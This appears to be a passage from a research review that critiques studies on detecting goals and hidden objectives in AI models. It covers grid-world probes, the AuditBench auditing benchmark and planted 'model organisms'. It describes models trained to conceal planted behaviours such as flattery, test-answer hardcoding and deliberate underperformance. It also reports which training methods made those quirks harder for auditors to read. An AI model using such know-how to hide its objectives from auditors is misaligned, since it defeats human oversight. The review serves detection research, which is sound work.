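The state of a language model is the text it has received, and its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. Nobody can list all those states or solve for the best policy, so the sampling ratio G can't be calculated. A researcher can still take labels from things she knows exactly, such as the loss she used to train the model or the best solution to a task she has set it.

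### Labels from the training signal

Xu and Rivera used the training loss. In 2024 they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices. The model was trained to predict each token from the text before it, and its loss for a token was the negative natural log of the probability it assigned to the correct token.

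The dense version learned from the average loss over all tokens, and the sparse version from one or ten random tokens per sequence. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to tell which version had produced a given set of activations. They tested it on new copies of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Orca-Math, a different collection of mathematics problems.

The classifier rated the one-token model as the most likely to be sparse, then the ten-token model, then the dense one. A classifier trained only on ten-token and dense models ranked the three in the same order. The ratings moved further apart as fine-tuning continued, and changing the random seed made almost no difference. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss. If that figure covers only dense models, it is weak evidence, since a classifier that labeled every model "dense" would score 100%. The order of the ratings is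 better evidence that the classifier detected a real difference between the models.

This is a test of goal-directedness only if a loss can stand in for a reward. In an MDP, the agent's actions determine which states it reaches and so which rewards it gets. Sparse rewards were expected to produce far-sighted policies because the agent has to learn to work towards a distant reward. A model trained on fixed text can't learn this from a sparse loss, because its predictions don't affect what it sees next.

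Moving the test to language models also assumes that learning from few tokens resembles having a sparse goal. This is the weaker of the two substitutions, because choosing tokens at random does not change what the model is learning to do. Suppose a solution has four tokens with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.4. The dense loss is their average, 1.0. The one-token loss is one of the four numbers, picked at random, so its average is also 1.0. Both losses train the model towards the same target, but the one-token loss gives a noisier estimate of the gradient. In Taxi, by contrast, removing the reward from 99% of states changes which policy is best.

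Xu and Rivera's appendix is inconsistent about which tokens the sparse loss uses. It defines the loss on a random subset of tokens, and the code calls a function with "random" in its name, but the accompanying explanation describes taking the last tokens. A loss on the last tokens would have a different target, because a GSM8K solution ends with the final answer.

If the tokens were random, the classifier may have detected noisy training or a smaller amount of learning. Either would produce the order one token, ten tokens, all tokens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on narrow data leaves marks in a model's activations.

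Several easy controls would help. A researcher could train the one-token model for longer, until it predicts held-out solutions as well as the dense one. She could also add noise to the dense model's updates and see whether the classifier starts to label it sparse, or test the original Llama-2-7B. Xu and Rivera describe pretraining as a very dense reward signal, so by their reasoning the original model should look dense. If the classifier labels it sparse, it is probably measuring how much fine-tuning a model has had.

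Another weakness is that the training examples came from only two models. Each text a model reads produces new activations, so the classifier could have thousands of examples, but any consistent difference between the two models would have been enough to separate them. The classifier's p / (1 − p) also now estimates how much more likely an activation is to come from one fine-tuned model than from the other, instead of estimating G.

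Xu and Rivera also tried the classifier on a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The classifier called this model sparse with about 66% accuracy, which they describe as preliminary and tentative. They count DPO as sparse because it updates the model only once per sequence of text. But DPO compares the probabilities of two whole answers, and each probability depends on every token in its answer. DPO is therefore sparse in judgements but dense in tokens, whereas the one-token loss is sparse in tokens. One could have argued for either label, so a score of 34% could also have been presented as a success.

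The experiment does show that a classifier can identify a training recipe from a model's activations. This could help an auditor check how a developer trained the model, whether or not the recipe produces goals.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

Researchers who test explanation methods have a similar problem. These methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's output. To check the scores, researchers often create synthetic data in which they know which features determine the correct answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of ground truth in such tests. One is which features determine the label in the process that generated the data. The other is which features influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on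 a spurious correlation.

Suppose a researcher draws birds whose species depends on both the beak and the wings, and a model learns to classify them by the wings alone. An explanation that gives the beak a score of zero describes the model correctly, even though the beak helps determine the species in the data. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, warn that scores derived from synthetic data hold for the most accurate possible model but may not hold for the imperfect models that training produces.

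The two groups avoid this problem in different ways. Lee and colleagues write the weights of small networks by hand, so they know how each one computes its output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues intervene on the input by removing the wings from the picture, then measure how much the prediction changes.

"Trained on a sparse loss" is a fact about what the model was given, and so is "rewarded for reaching the cheese". *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 3.5 million parameters that was rewarded for reaching cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner.

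Mini and colleagues looked at 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for nearby cheese. A detector trained with the label "seeks cheese" would therefore have learned from a label that described the reward exactly but was wrong about the network's behaviour in more than a quarter of these mazes.

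They also tested the network's internals by intervening on them. Halfway through the network, they found eleven channels (grids of activations) that tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the decision point in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. Moving the actual cheese was more effective, so other parts of the network must track it too.

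### A task with a known best solution

The other way to keep some ground truth is to give a language model a task simple enough to solve exactly. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written out as text, with one token per cell. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floor to mazes with no circular routes. They used ten random grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

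A standard search algorithm, A*, found the shortest paths, so the researchers could mark every move as best or not. This labelling depends on the model seeing the whole grid. If some cells were hidden, the best move would depend on what an agent ought to expect behind them. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding cells but gave up, because GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and walked into known dead ends. The researchers could not tell whether such moves came from a lack of skill or from some other goal.

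With the whole grid visible, the share of best moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in mazes. Random moves would score about 50% on open floor, where two of the four directions usually shorten the path, and less in mazes.

The model did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These edits change the correct moves without changing the difficulty, so a model that just tended to move right would have done worse on some of the edited grids. The results are good evidence that the text marking the goal square guides the model's moves.

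These results do not show that the model's only goal is to reach the square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square in every run, but it also sometimes took the key when there was no door to open. In another set of grids, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that they described at length in the prompt how to pick up keys and told the model that keys open doors. In the two-path grids, the model also loses nothing by taking the key, so taking it is consistent with pursuing only the goal. The model did succeed less often there when the key was present (71.4%, against 75.5% without it), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

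### Reading the map from activations

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason. Each probe received an activation and a cell's coordinates, and predicted what the cell held. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe got 75.7% of cells right and a linear probe got 39.1%. The researchers concluded that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

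That comparison is unfair to the linear probe. For any given activation, a linear classifier that receives the coordinates as two numbers has to divide the grid into one convex region per type of cell, so it can't represent the ring of walls around the edge, whatever the model encodes. A fairer test would train a separate linear probe for each cell, or train one to predict the goal's row and column. When the researchers trained probes to predict the distance to the goal, the linear ones explained more of the variation than the nonlinear ones, both before reasoning (0.42 against 0.40) and after it (0.47 against 0.36).

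The overall accuracy of 75.7% also needs a baseline. The example grids in the prompts have an outer ring of walls, which takes up 40 cells in an 11-by-11 grid. A rule that ignores the activations and labels the ring "wall" and everything inside it "open" gets 119 of 121 cells right (98%) when the grid has no inner walls, and about 72% right in a maze with the usual layout. The probe does worse than this rule on many grids, probably because the researchers repeated rare cell types in its training data until all types were equally common, which makes a probe more likely to label cells as agents or goals.

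The positions of the agent and the goal are more informative. The probe's single most likely cell for each was exactly right less often as grids grew, but its average error stayed below two steps even at 15 by 15. If goals are spread evenly over such a grid, always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 steps on average. The activations clearly contain information about the goal's approximate location.

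The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after the model reasoned about its move. A validator who probed only the later activations would have concluded that the model represents its surroundings much less accurately.

### When the probe supplies part of the standard

Arghal and colleagues judged each move against both the real grid and the map decoded from the activations at that step:

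| Grids | Best on the real grid | Best on the decoded map | Wrong on the real grid but best on the decoded map, as a share of wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| More walls (density 0.6) | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Mazes (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

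The last column averages 57.9%, the share that the researchers put down to an imprecise map.

This comparison introduces a new circularity. It was meant to judge the model's behaviour by a standard that didn't depend on a detector, but the decoded map comes from a probe, which is itself a detector and makes mistakes. The probe was also trained to predict the real grid, not the model's beliefs about it, so a perfect probe would reproduce the real grid exactly and the last column would drop to zero. The column is above zero only because the probe makes errors, and nobody knows which of those errors the model shares.

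The map also depends on how the researchers train the probe, so the same model can appear to have different beliefs. They trained their main probe on grids of all sizes, and it recognised the goal cell at least 83% of the time at every size. Probes trained on a single size recognised it 99% of the time on 7-by-7 grids but only 41% on 15-by-15 grids.

Some wrong moves will also look right on the decoded map by chance. If a map put the goal in an unrelated place, a given move would be best about half the time on open floor and perhaps a quarter to a half of the time among walls. The figures for grids with many walls are close to these chance rates. The 88.4% for grids with few walls is well above them, but only 5.5% of moves on those grids were wrong.

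At every grid size, the real grid also accounts for more of the model's moves than the decoded map does. We would expect the opposite if the decoded map were a better guide to what the model believes. Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing a single most likely cell discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid.

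Allowing more candidates makes the test easier to pass. If a move counts as right whenever it is best for at least one candidate, and there are candidates on every side of the agent, then every move counts as right. This is the same triviality problem as before, caused by uncertain beliefs instead of contrived rewards. Scoring how much the candidates improve predictions over random moves, as MEG does for goals, would avoid it.

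A researcher could avoid this circularity by making fake decoded maps, in which the real grid's goal is shifted by a random amount with the same average error as the probe. If 55% of the wrong moves fit the fake maps, the probe's 57.9% is mostly noise. If only 30% fit, the probe's errors do reflect something the model acts on.

She could also change the activations, as Mini and colleagues did, so that the probe detects a different goal, and then check whether the model moves toward that goal. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations at the kind of tokens their probes had used, the model's moves did not change, so its information about the goal may come from elsewhere.

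### Decoding plans and hidden subgoals

Arghal and colleagues also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The labels were the moves the model went on to make, which are known with certainty. However, a powerful probe could extract the map from the activations and compute the route itself. To limit this, the researchers had the probe predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't build each prediction on the one before. They also compared probes with one, two and four layers. If the probes were computing the route themselves, the four-layer probe should have done best, but the two-layer probe did best overall.

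| Moves the two-layer probe predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The next one | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| The next five, all in order | 7.3% | Lower |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time for one move and 0.1% for five. This is a weak baseline for five moves because routes often go straight. A probe that decoded only the rough direction of the goal could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct. A better baseline would repeat the most likely first move, or plan a route from the decoded positions of the agent and the goal.

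The probe's 66.5% accuracy also shows how much probes miss. By the end of its reasoning, the model has nearly always settled on a move, with a probability close to 1, yet the probe gets a third of these moves wrong. The model may store the decision at the tokens of its written reasoning, which it can attend to, rather than at the three tokens the probe reads. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a plan.

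In these experiments the prompt names the goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the goal is hidden. The researchers generated moves by expert agents in a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells. Each expert pursued three subgoals in sequence, each of which was to visit a particular pair of colours in order. The researchers then trained a six-layer transformer (the type of network used in language models) from scratch to predict the experts' moves. Its training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels.

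A linear probe on the transformer's activations identified the expert's current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. There are four subgoals, so guessing gives 25%.

The list of training tasks suggests a much stronger baseline. Each subgoal is followed by one of only two others, so someone who remembers only the last colour the expert visited knows the current subgoal once the expert has reached that subgoal's first colour. Before that, the chance of guessing it is one in two, or one in four at the start of the task. If every leg takes equally long, the average accuracy is 71%. The probe's 50% shows that some information about the subgoal is present, but a memory of recent colours would be enough to explain it.

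A causal test by Kobayashi and colleagues is more convincing. They froze the transformer and, for each subgoal, trained a small linear controller that modifies the activations at one layer. By switching the controllers on in the right order, they got the transformer to complete tasks with six subgoals, in orders it had never seen. The transformer must therefore contain reusable computations for heading to a given pair of colours. Control worked best with the controller in the middle of the network, while the probe stayed accurate up to the final layers, so the layer where a subgoal is easiest to read is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

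They also trained a second network to produce controllers without any subgoal labels. It learned to switch controllers at about the moments when the expert changed subgoals. Because it never saw the labels, this agreement is a real test against known answers. But those answers are about the expert, and a network can represent the goals of someone whose moves it predicts without having any goals itself. For a detector of goals, the label "the expert is heading for blue" is again a fact about the data, not about the network's own goals.

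### What each step loses

The table follows the labels from the smallest environments to language models:

| Setting | Known exactly | Approximated | No longer possible to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPs small enough to count policies | Transitions, best policies, how each policy was made | G, to any precision, by counting | Whether G deserves the name "goal-directedness" |
| MDPs with ten states | The same | G, through a classifier that sees a few features | G for most individual policies, which are too rare to count |
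| Taxi | Transitions, rewards, how each policy was trained | Near-optimal policies, through training runs | What G should be for most policies |
| Llama-2-7B with sparse or dense loss | Which loss, data and number of tokens the researchers used | Reward, through a loss; a sparse goal, through fewer tokens; the policy, through activations | G; whether the model is near-optimal for any reward |
| GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds | The grid, the assigned goal, the best moves | The model's policy, through ten attempts per grid; its map and plans, through probes | What the model believes about the grid; whether the assigned goal is the one it pursues |

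One of the two language model studies uses labels based on the loss. These labels cover the whole model, so they could in principle train a detector that works on any text, but they aren't tied to a goal. The other study uses grid worlds, which have a definite goal and a correct answer for every move, but only for a task that the researchers chose. A model that scores 100% in the grid worlds may behave quite differently on a task for which nobody can compute the best solution.

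The environment, the kind of training, the detector's input and the meaning of "sparse" all change between Taxi and Llama-2-7B, so if a detector fails on the language model, nobody can tell which change was responsible. As an intermediate experiment, a researcher could take an environment small enough to count its policies, train small transformers to carry out policies whose G she has calculated, and test whether a probe on their activations recovers G. Only the detector's input would change, and she would still know the correct G for every network.

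## Planting a known goal in a language model

A researcher who can't find a language model with a known goal can try to make one. She picks a behaviour, trains it into a model, and gives the model to someone else to work out what she picked. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

The label is still an origin label, because it records what the researcher put into the training. But it is more specific than "trained on a sparse loss", and she can partly check it by prompting the model. If she trained a model to flatter users, and a method given no information about that training reports flattery, the method has detected the planted goal.

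### The auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues turned this idea into a contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of pleasing reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One tool the teams used was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into many features, some with a recognisable meaning.

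Three successes out of four is encouraging, but with so few teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, and because it had a planted objective, their results can't show how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

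Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer is no use for a second round. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it many more models to investigate.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

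Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the models revealed the planted behaviour when asked, so they were then trained not to. An automated system tried to get them to reveal it, and another model rewrote their answers to remove anything revealing. Half of the models were trained to imitate the rewritten answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The other half were trained with KTO, which uses both good and bad examples, with the revealing answers as the bad ones. Both halves were also trained on conversations that showed the planted behaviour, so that they would keep it. Each behaviour has four versions because there were two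 methods for planting it and two for hiding it.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
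| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues many openings as plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's messages in many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues many answers that something else has begun | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a push towards honesty, added to the activations | 22.3% |

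The three best tools used many inputs written by an auxiliary model. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

Tools that use the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained with documents and SFT, five such tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the KTO models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Someone who had tested such a tool only on models trained with documents and SFT would have concluded that it works. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model (documents and SFT) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and KTO).

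A tool may also score poorly because the investigator uses it badly. On a model that cheats at programming by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking generic coding questions. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features about governance raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also scored the tools directly, using a classifier that was given the planted behaviour to judge whether each tool output would point an auditor towards it.

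The larger problem for validating a detector is that the investigator is told to identify a planted behaviour, so it never has to decide whether one exists, as a detector must. With ten guesses, it could also be right by luck, since "flatters the user" is a reasonable guess about many language models. A simple control would be to run the investigator on the untrained Llama and count how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours.

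The model may also have had problematic behaviors before anyone planted a goal in it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that an investigator can find a real problem that nobody planted, and the scoring counts this as a miss.

Training can add further habits by accident. In a scan of 11,060 investigation transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models carried on past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from KTO models. The cause was a bug that put a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been in, on average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%. Before the correction, a detector could have separated KTO models from the untrained Llama by this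 habit alone.

### Equally strong quirks, unequal detection

Some of AuditBench's models show their behaviour more strongly than others, which may partly explain why those models are easier to audit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed most of this difference by planting the same quirk in many ways and matching its strength. They used three harmless quirks: eight false beliefs about baking cakes (such as that the oven should be set to 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

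Their main model was OLMo 2 1B, whose training data are public. They used seven training methods:

- **Conversations.** SFT on examples of the quirk, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data (two methods).
- **Documents.** SFT on synthetic documents that express the quirk indirectly, again with and without mixing (two methods).
- **Preferences.** DPO on pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the quirk, with and without mixing (two methods).
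- **Integrated DPO.** A rerun of OLMo's own DPO stage, in which less than 2.5% of the 378,301 preference pairs carry the quirk.

The first six methods start from a finished model. Integrated DPO imitates a case where a developer's normal training data happens to favour the quirk.

Combining each of three quirks with each of seven methods gives 21 models. Szablewski and colleagues made another 21 from Gemma 3 1B, 14 by retraining the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order, and 5 by retraining submarine models on newly generated data, for a total of 61.

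They also made 96 distilled models. In distillation, a teacher model that has the quirk answers a set of prompts, and a student model without the quirk is trained on the answers. Each student's base model was different from its teacher's. The teachers were models from all seven methods, plus models that showed the quirk only because they were prompted to.

The researchers matched the strength of each quirk by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data until a similar share of responses showed it. In the OLMo models, training raised this share from 3% to 23–31% for cakes, from 3% to 9–15% for Italian food and from 21% to 75–81% for submarines. The labels are therefore matters of degree. A model labelled "prefers Italian food" shows the preference in about one relevant answer in nine, and the model labelled "no submarine quirk" brings up submarines in a fifth of military discussions.

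The versions are also less closely matched than they appear on the rarest quirk, Italian food. Their rates range from 9.2% to 14.5%. After subtracting the 3% rate from before training, the strongest version has almost twice as much of the planted quirk as the weakest.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried four methods of reading the quirk from the model's internals:

- **Activation oracles** are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator that doesn't know the quirk reads the descriptions and guesses.
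- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, and an investigator looks for a theme in the resulting text.
- **The logit lens** converts activations at some layer into the tokens they favour. The score is the total probability of quirk-related tokens among the top 100.
- **The Jacobian lens** does the same with a correction for how representations change between layers.

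In the main results, all four work on activation differences, which the researchers compute by subtracting the activations of a reference model taken from an earlier stage of training. The table gives the logit lens scores at the last layer for the OLMo submarine models. It omits the models trained on documents because an investigator could often guess their quirk from their ordinary answers to unrelated prompts.

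| Training method | Military answers that mention submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, and the model that mentions submarines most often has the lowest score. Differences in goal strength can't explain this, since they would give that model the highest score.

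With activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% for those trained with integrated DPO. With steering, the integrated models also ranked last or second to last for every quirk. The logit lens gave one exception, the Italian-food quirk, where the integrated model scored highest. That exception is doubtful because the score comes from the middle layer, where the paper's appendix puts readings for this quirk at or below the noise floor.

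Quirks were even harder to identify in the distilled models. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, and in only 5.6% when the teacher had been trained with DPO. The latter rate is close to the false-alarm rate at the middle layer. When Szablewski and colleagues applied the judge for one quirk to models with another, their upper estimates of the false-alarm rate were 2.7% to 6.4% at that layer and 0% at the later one. They suggest that the other models are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style that students are never trained on. Identification rates were high for students of prompted teachers, however, perhaps because some of these students also showed the quirk in unrelated conversations.

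Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* had reported that even a small amount made them harder to read. Here, in eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing lowered detection twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Changing the order of the data also had little effect, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to read anyway. Regenerating the submarine data lowered the logit lens and steering scores, though the quirk stayed about as strong. Switching to Gemma sometimes changed which training method produced the most readable models.

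For Italian food, the integrated model learned from rewritten pairs in OLMo's own dataset, while the other DPO models learned from pairs in other datasets. This complicates the main result, because either the integration or the data could have made the quirk harder to read. The cake models give a fairer comparison, because the integrated and ordinary DPO versions used the same quirk data.

All of these scores depend on a reference model. Without one, the last-layer score of the most readable submarine model falls from 68.7% to about 0.001%. An auditor who suspects that a goal arose during normal training may not have an earlier version of the model known to lack it.

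We don't know how closely any of these models resembles one that acquired a goal naturally. They have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, and even integrated DPO changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be harder to detect, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Their results show that the detection rate on one kind of planted model can be much higher than the rate on another kind with an equally strong quirk.

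### Damage beyond the quirk

Two models can show a quirk equally often when one of them has become much worse at everything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check for this before using a model to test anything. They compare each model with the base model it came from:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is there | How often the model shows it when the trigger is present, and when it is absent |
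| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on questions from the model's field |
| Conversation | Score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades the answers |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell the model's written reasoning on maths problems from the base model's |
| Natural activations | What share of the tokens decoded from the change in activations relate to the planted behaviour |

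Every score except the one for the behaviour itself runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no worse than the base model or indistinguishable from it. For example, if the judge can tell the two models' reasoning apart 77% of the time, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.77) = 0.46. Guessing would be right 50% of the time and give a score of 1.

Wang and colleagues found roughly this in Pando, a set of models that Zhong and colleagues released in 2026. Each model had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no to questions about buying a car. In a sample of 80, the average conversation score was 86% of the base model's, and the score for natural reasoning was 0.47. Retraining on the same rules with DPO raised these to about 94% and 0.88.

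Wang and colleagues also examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. The base model scored 5.34 on MT-Bench, the three models trained on conversations with mixed-in data scored between 3.79 and 4.15, and the integrated models scored between 5.16 and 5.59. Matching the models on quirk strength had therefore left large differences in general quality, which a detector might respond to. In the two cake models trained on documents, almost a quarter of the decoded tokens were about the quirk's subject, such as "recipe", compared with almost none in the other cake models.

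Their advice is to use DPO instead of SFT, to avoid mixing in chat data without a specific reason, and to move the trained weights part of the way back to the base model:

new weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × trained weights

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B models with planted medical biases, such as recommending aggressive treatment because a patient is young. One such model showed its bias as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and the frequency dropped below their threshold only at q = 0.6 or less. As q fell, the model's accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's.

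The advice against mixing comes from the same experiments, in which adding chat data made the models' reasoning easier to recognise in all six comparisons because the models picked up the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Since Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing doesn't reliably hide a quirk either, there is little reason to treat it as a standard precaution.

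These criteria detect accidental damage well, but they don't measure realism. Moving the weights towards the base model improves the scores almost automatically, because the base model itself would score perfectly. A model that developed a goal over months of ordinary training might differ from its earlier versions in many ways. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies and that researchers could over-optimise for them.

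### Are healthier models harder or easier to read?

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made a quirk harder to read. Wang and colleagues report that models closer to the base model were easier to read with the logit lens. Both results cover the same OLMo models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference between them.

The most important difference is the reference model. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the tests on the 19 models, each with and without a reference, and correlated the results with the models' general quality after adjusting for differences between the quirks:

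| Test | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle, with reference | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Activation oracle, without reference | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Logit lens, with reference | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Logit lens, without reference | +0.76 | +0.61 |

Only the last row shows a clear relationship. The same test also correlated at +0.58 with natural reasoning. Szablewski and colleagues' main results all use a reference, and Wang and colleagues found nothing that contradicts them in those conditions. But with only 19 models, they can't rule out a moderate relationship.

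The submarine model made with integrated DPO shows how both findings can hold. It had the lowest logit lens score of the five submarine models when a reference was used, but the highest in Wang and colleagues' replication without one, though that score was only 0.087%, compared with 0.016% for the two models trained on conversations.

These tiny scores may not reflect the quirk. They come from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found that readings taken without a reference did not rise above the noise floor for any model. The tokens counted as related to submarines included "/sub", "rail" and "defenders", which could easily come from something else. Running the same test on the untrained OLMo would help settle this. If "/sub" is just as prominent there, SFT has suppressed some ordinary vocabulary that DPO left unchanged.

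That would fit another of Wang and colleagues' findings, that the relationship mostly reflects the choice between DPO and SFT. A randomly chosen DPO model beats a randomly chosen SFT model on MMLU 90% of the time and on the logit lens without a reference 96% of the time. DPO could improve both scores without either affecting the other.

Realism also has different meanings in the two papers. Szablewski and colleagues use it to describe how the quirk got into the model, while Wang and colleagues use it to describe how little else changed. Integrated DPO does well by both standards, whereas ordinary DPO changes little else in the model but does not imitate normal training.

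Wang and colleagues found further evidence in Pando by comparing each original model with its retrained version. Models whose general scores improved more also tended to show larger gains from retraining in how well the logit lens recovered their hidden rule. Of the nine tools they tried, only the logit lens gave a robust result.

Differences in rule simplicity nearly misled Wang and colleagues in a simpler analysis of the original Pando models. Models with better general scores had rules that were easier to recover with almost every tool. The same was true for an investigator that saw only ten questions with the model's answers and never used the model, so the model's general ability couldn't have helped it. Some rules were simpler than they looked. Half of the rules with two levels of decisions, for example, gave the same answers as a rule about a single attribute of the car. Simple rules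 are easier to guess, and training them into a model damages it less. The correlations disappeared after Wang and colleagues adjusted for simplicity. Their before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because the rule stays the same.

In the medical models, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. For the gender bias, models with better conversation scores tended to show fewer bias-related tokens in the Jacobian lens (a correlation of −0.40), while for the race bias, models with better medical accuracy tended to show more of them (+0.49). Overall, the evidence doesn't support a rule that healthy models are generally easier or harder to read. Researchers should still report a model's condition, because a detector that works only on damaged models is of little use.

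### A goal or a trained reflex?

The researcher knows exactly which data she used to train the model, but she knows how often the behaviour appears only for a particular set of prompts and a particular judge. Szablewski and colleagues measured the cake quirk in 23% to 31% of their OLMo models' responses, while Wang and colleagues reported about 71% for two of the cake models. Judges also make mistakes. Szablewski and colleagues' judge agreed with the labels on 99% of its test responses for cakes but only 89% for Italian food.

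We can only infer from these facts that the model has a goal, and most of the planted behaviours don't require one. A model can mention submarines whenever it reads about a war without trying to bring anything about. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' medical models learned to pick a certain kind of answer for a certain kind of patient. A method that finds these behaviours has found habits, and we don't know whether it would also find a goal.

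Some of AuditBench's behaviours sound like goals. For example, one model "secretly wants" its user to become emotionally attached. The check on this label was whether the model's responses in 50 scenarios looked like attempts to create attachment. A model that had only learned to be affectionate could pass this check.

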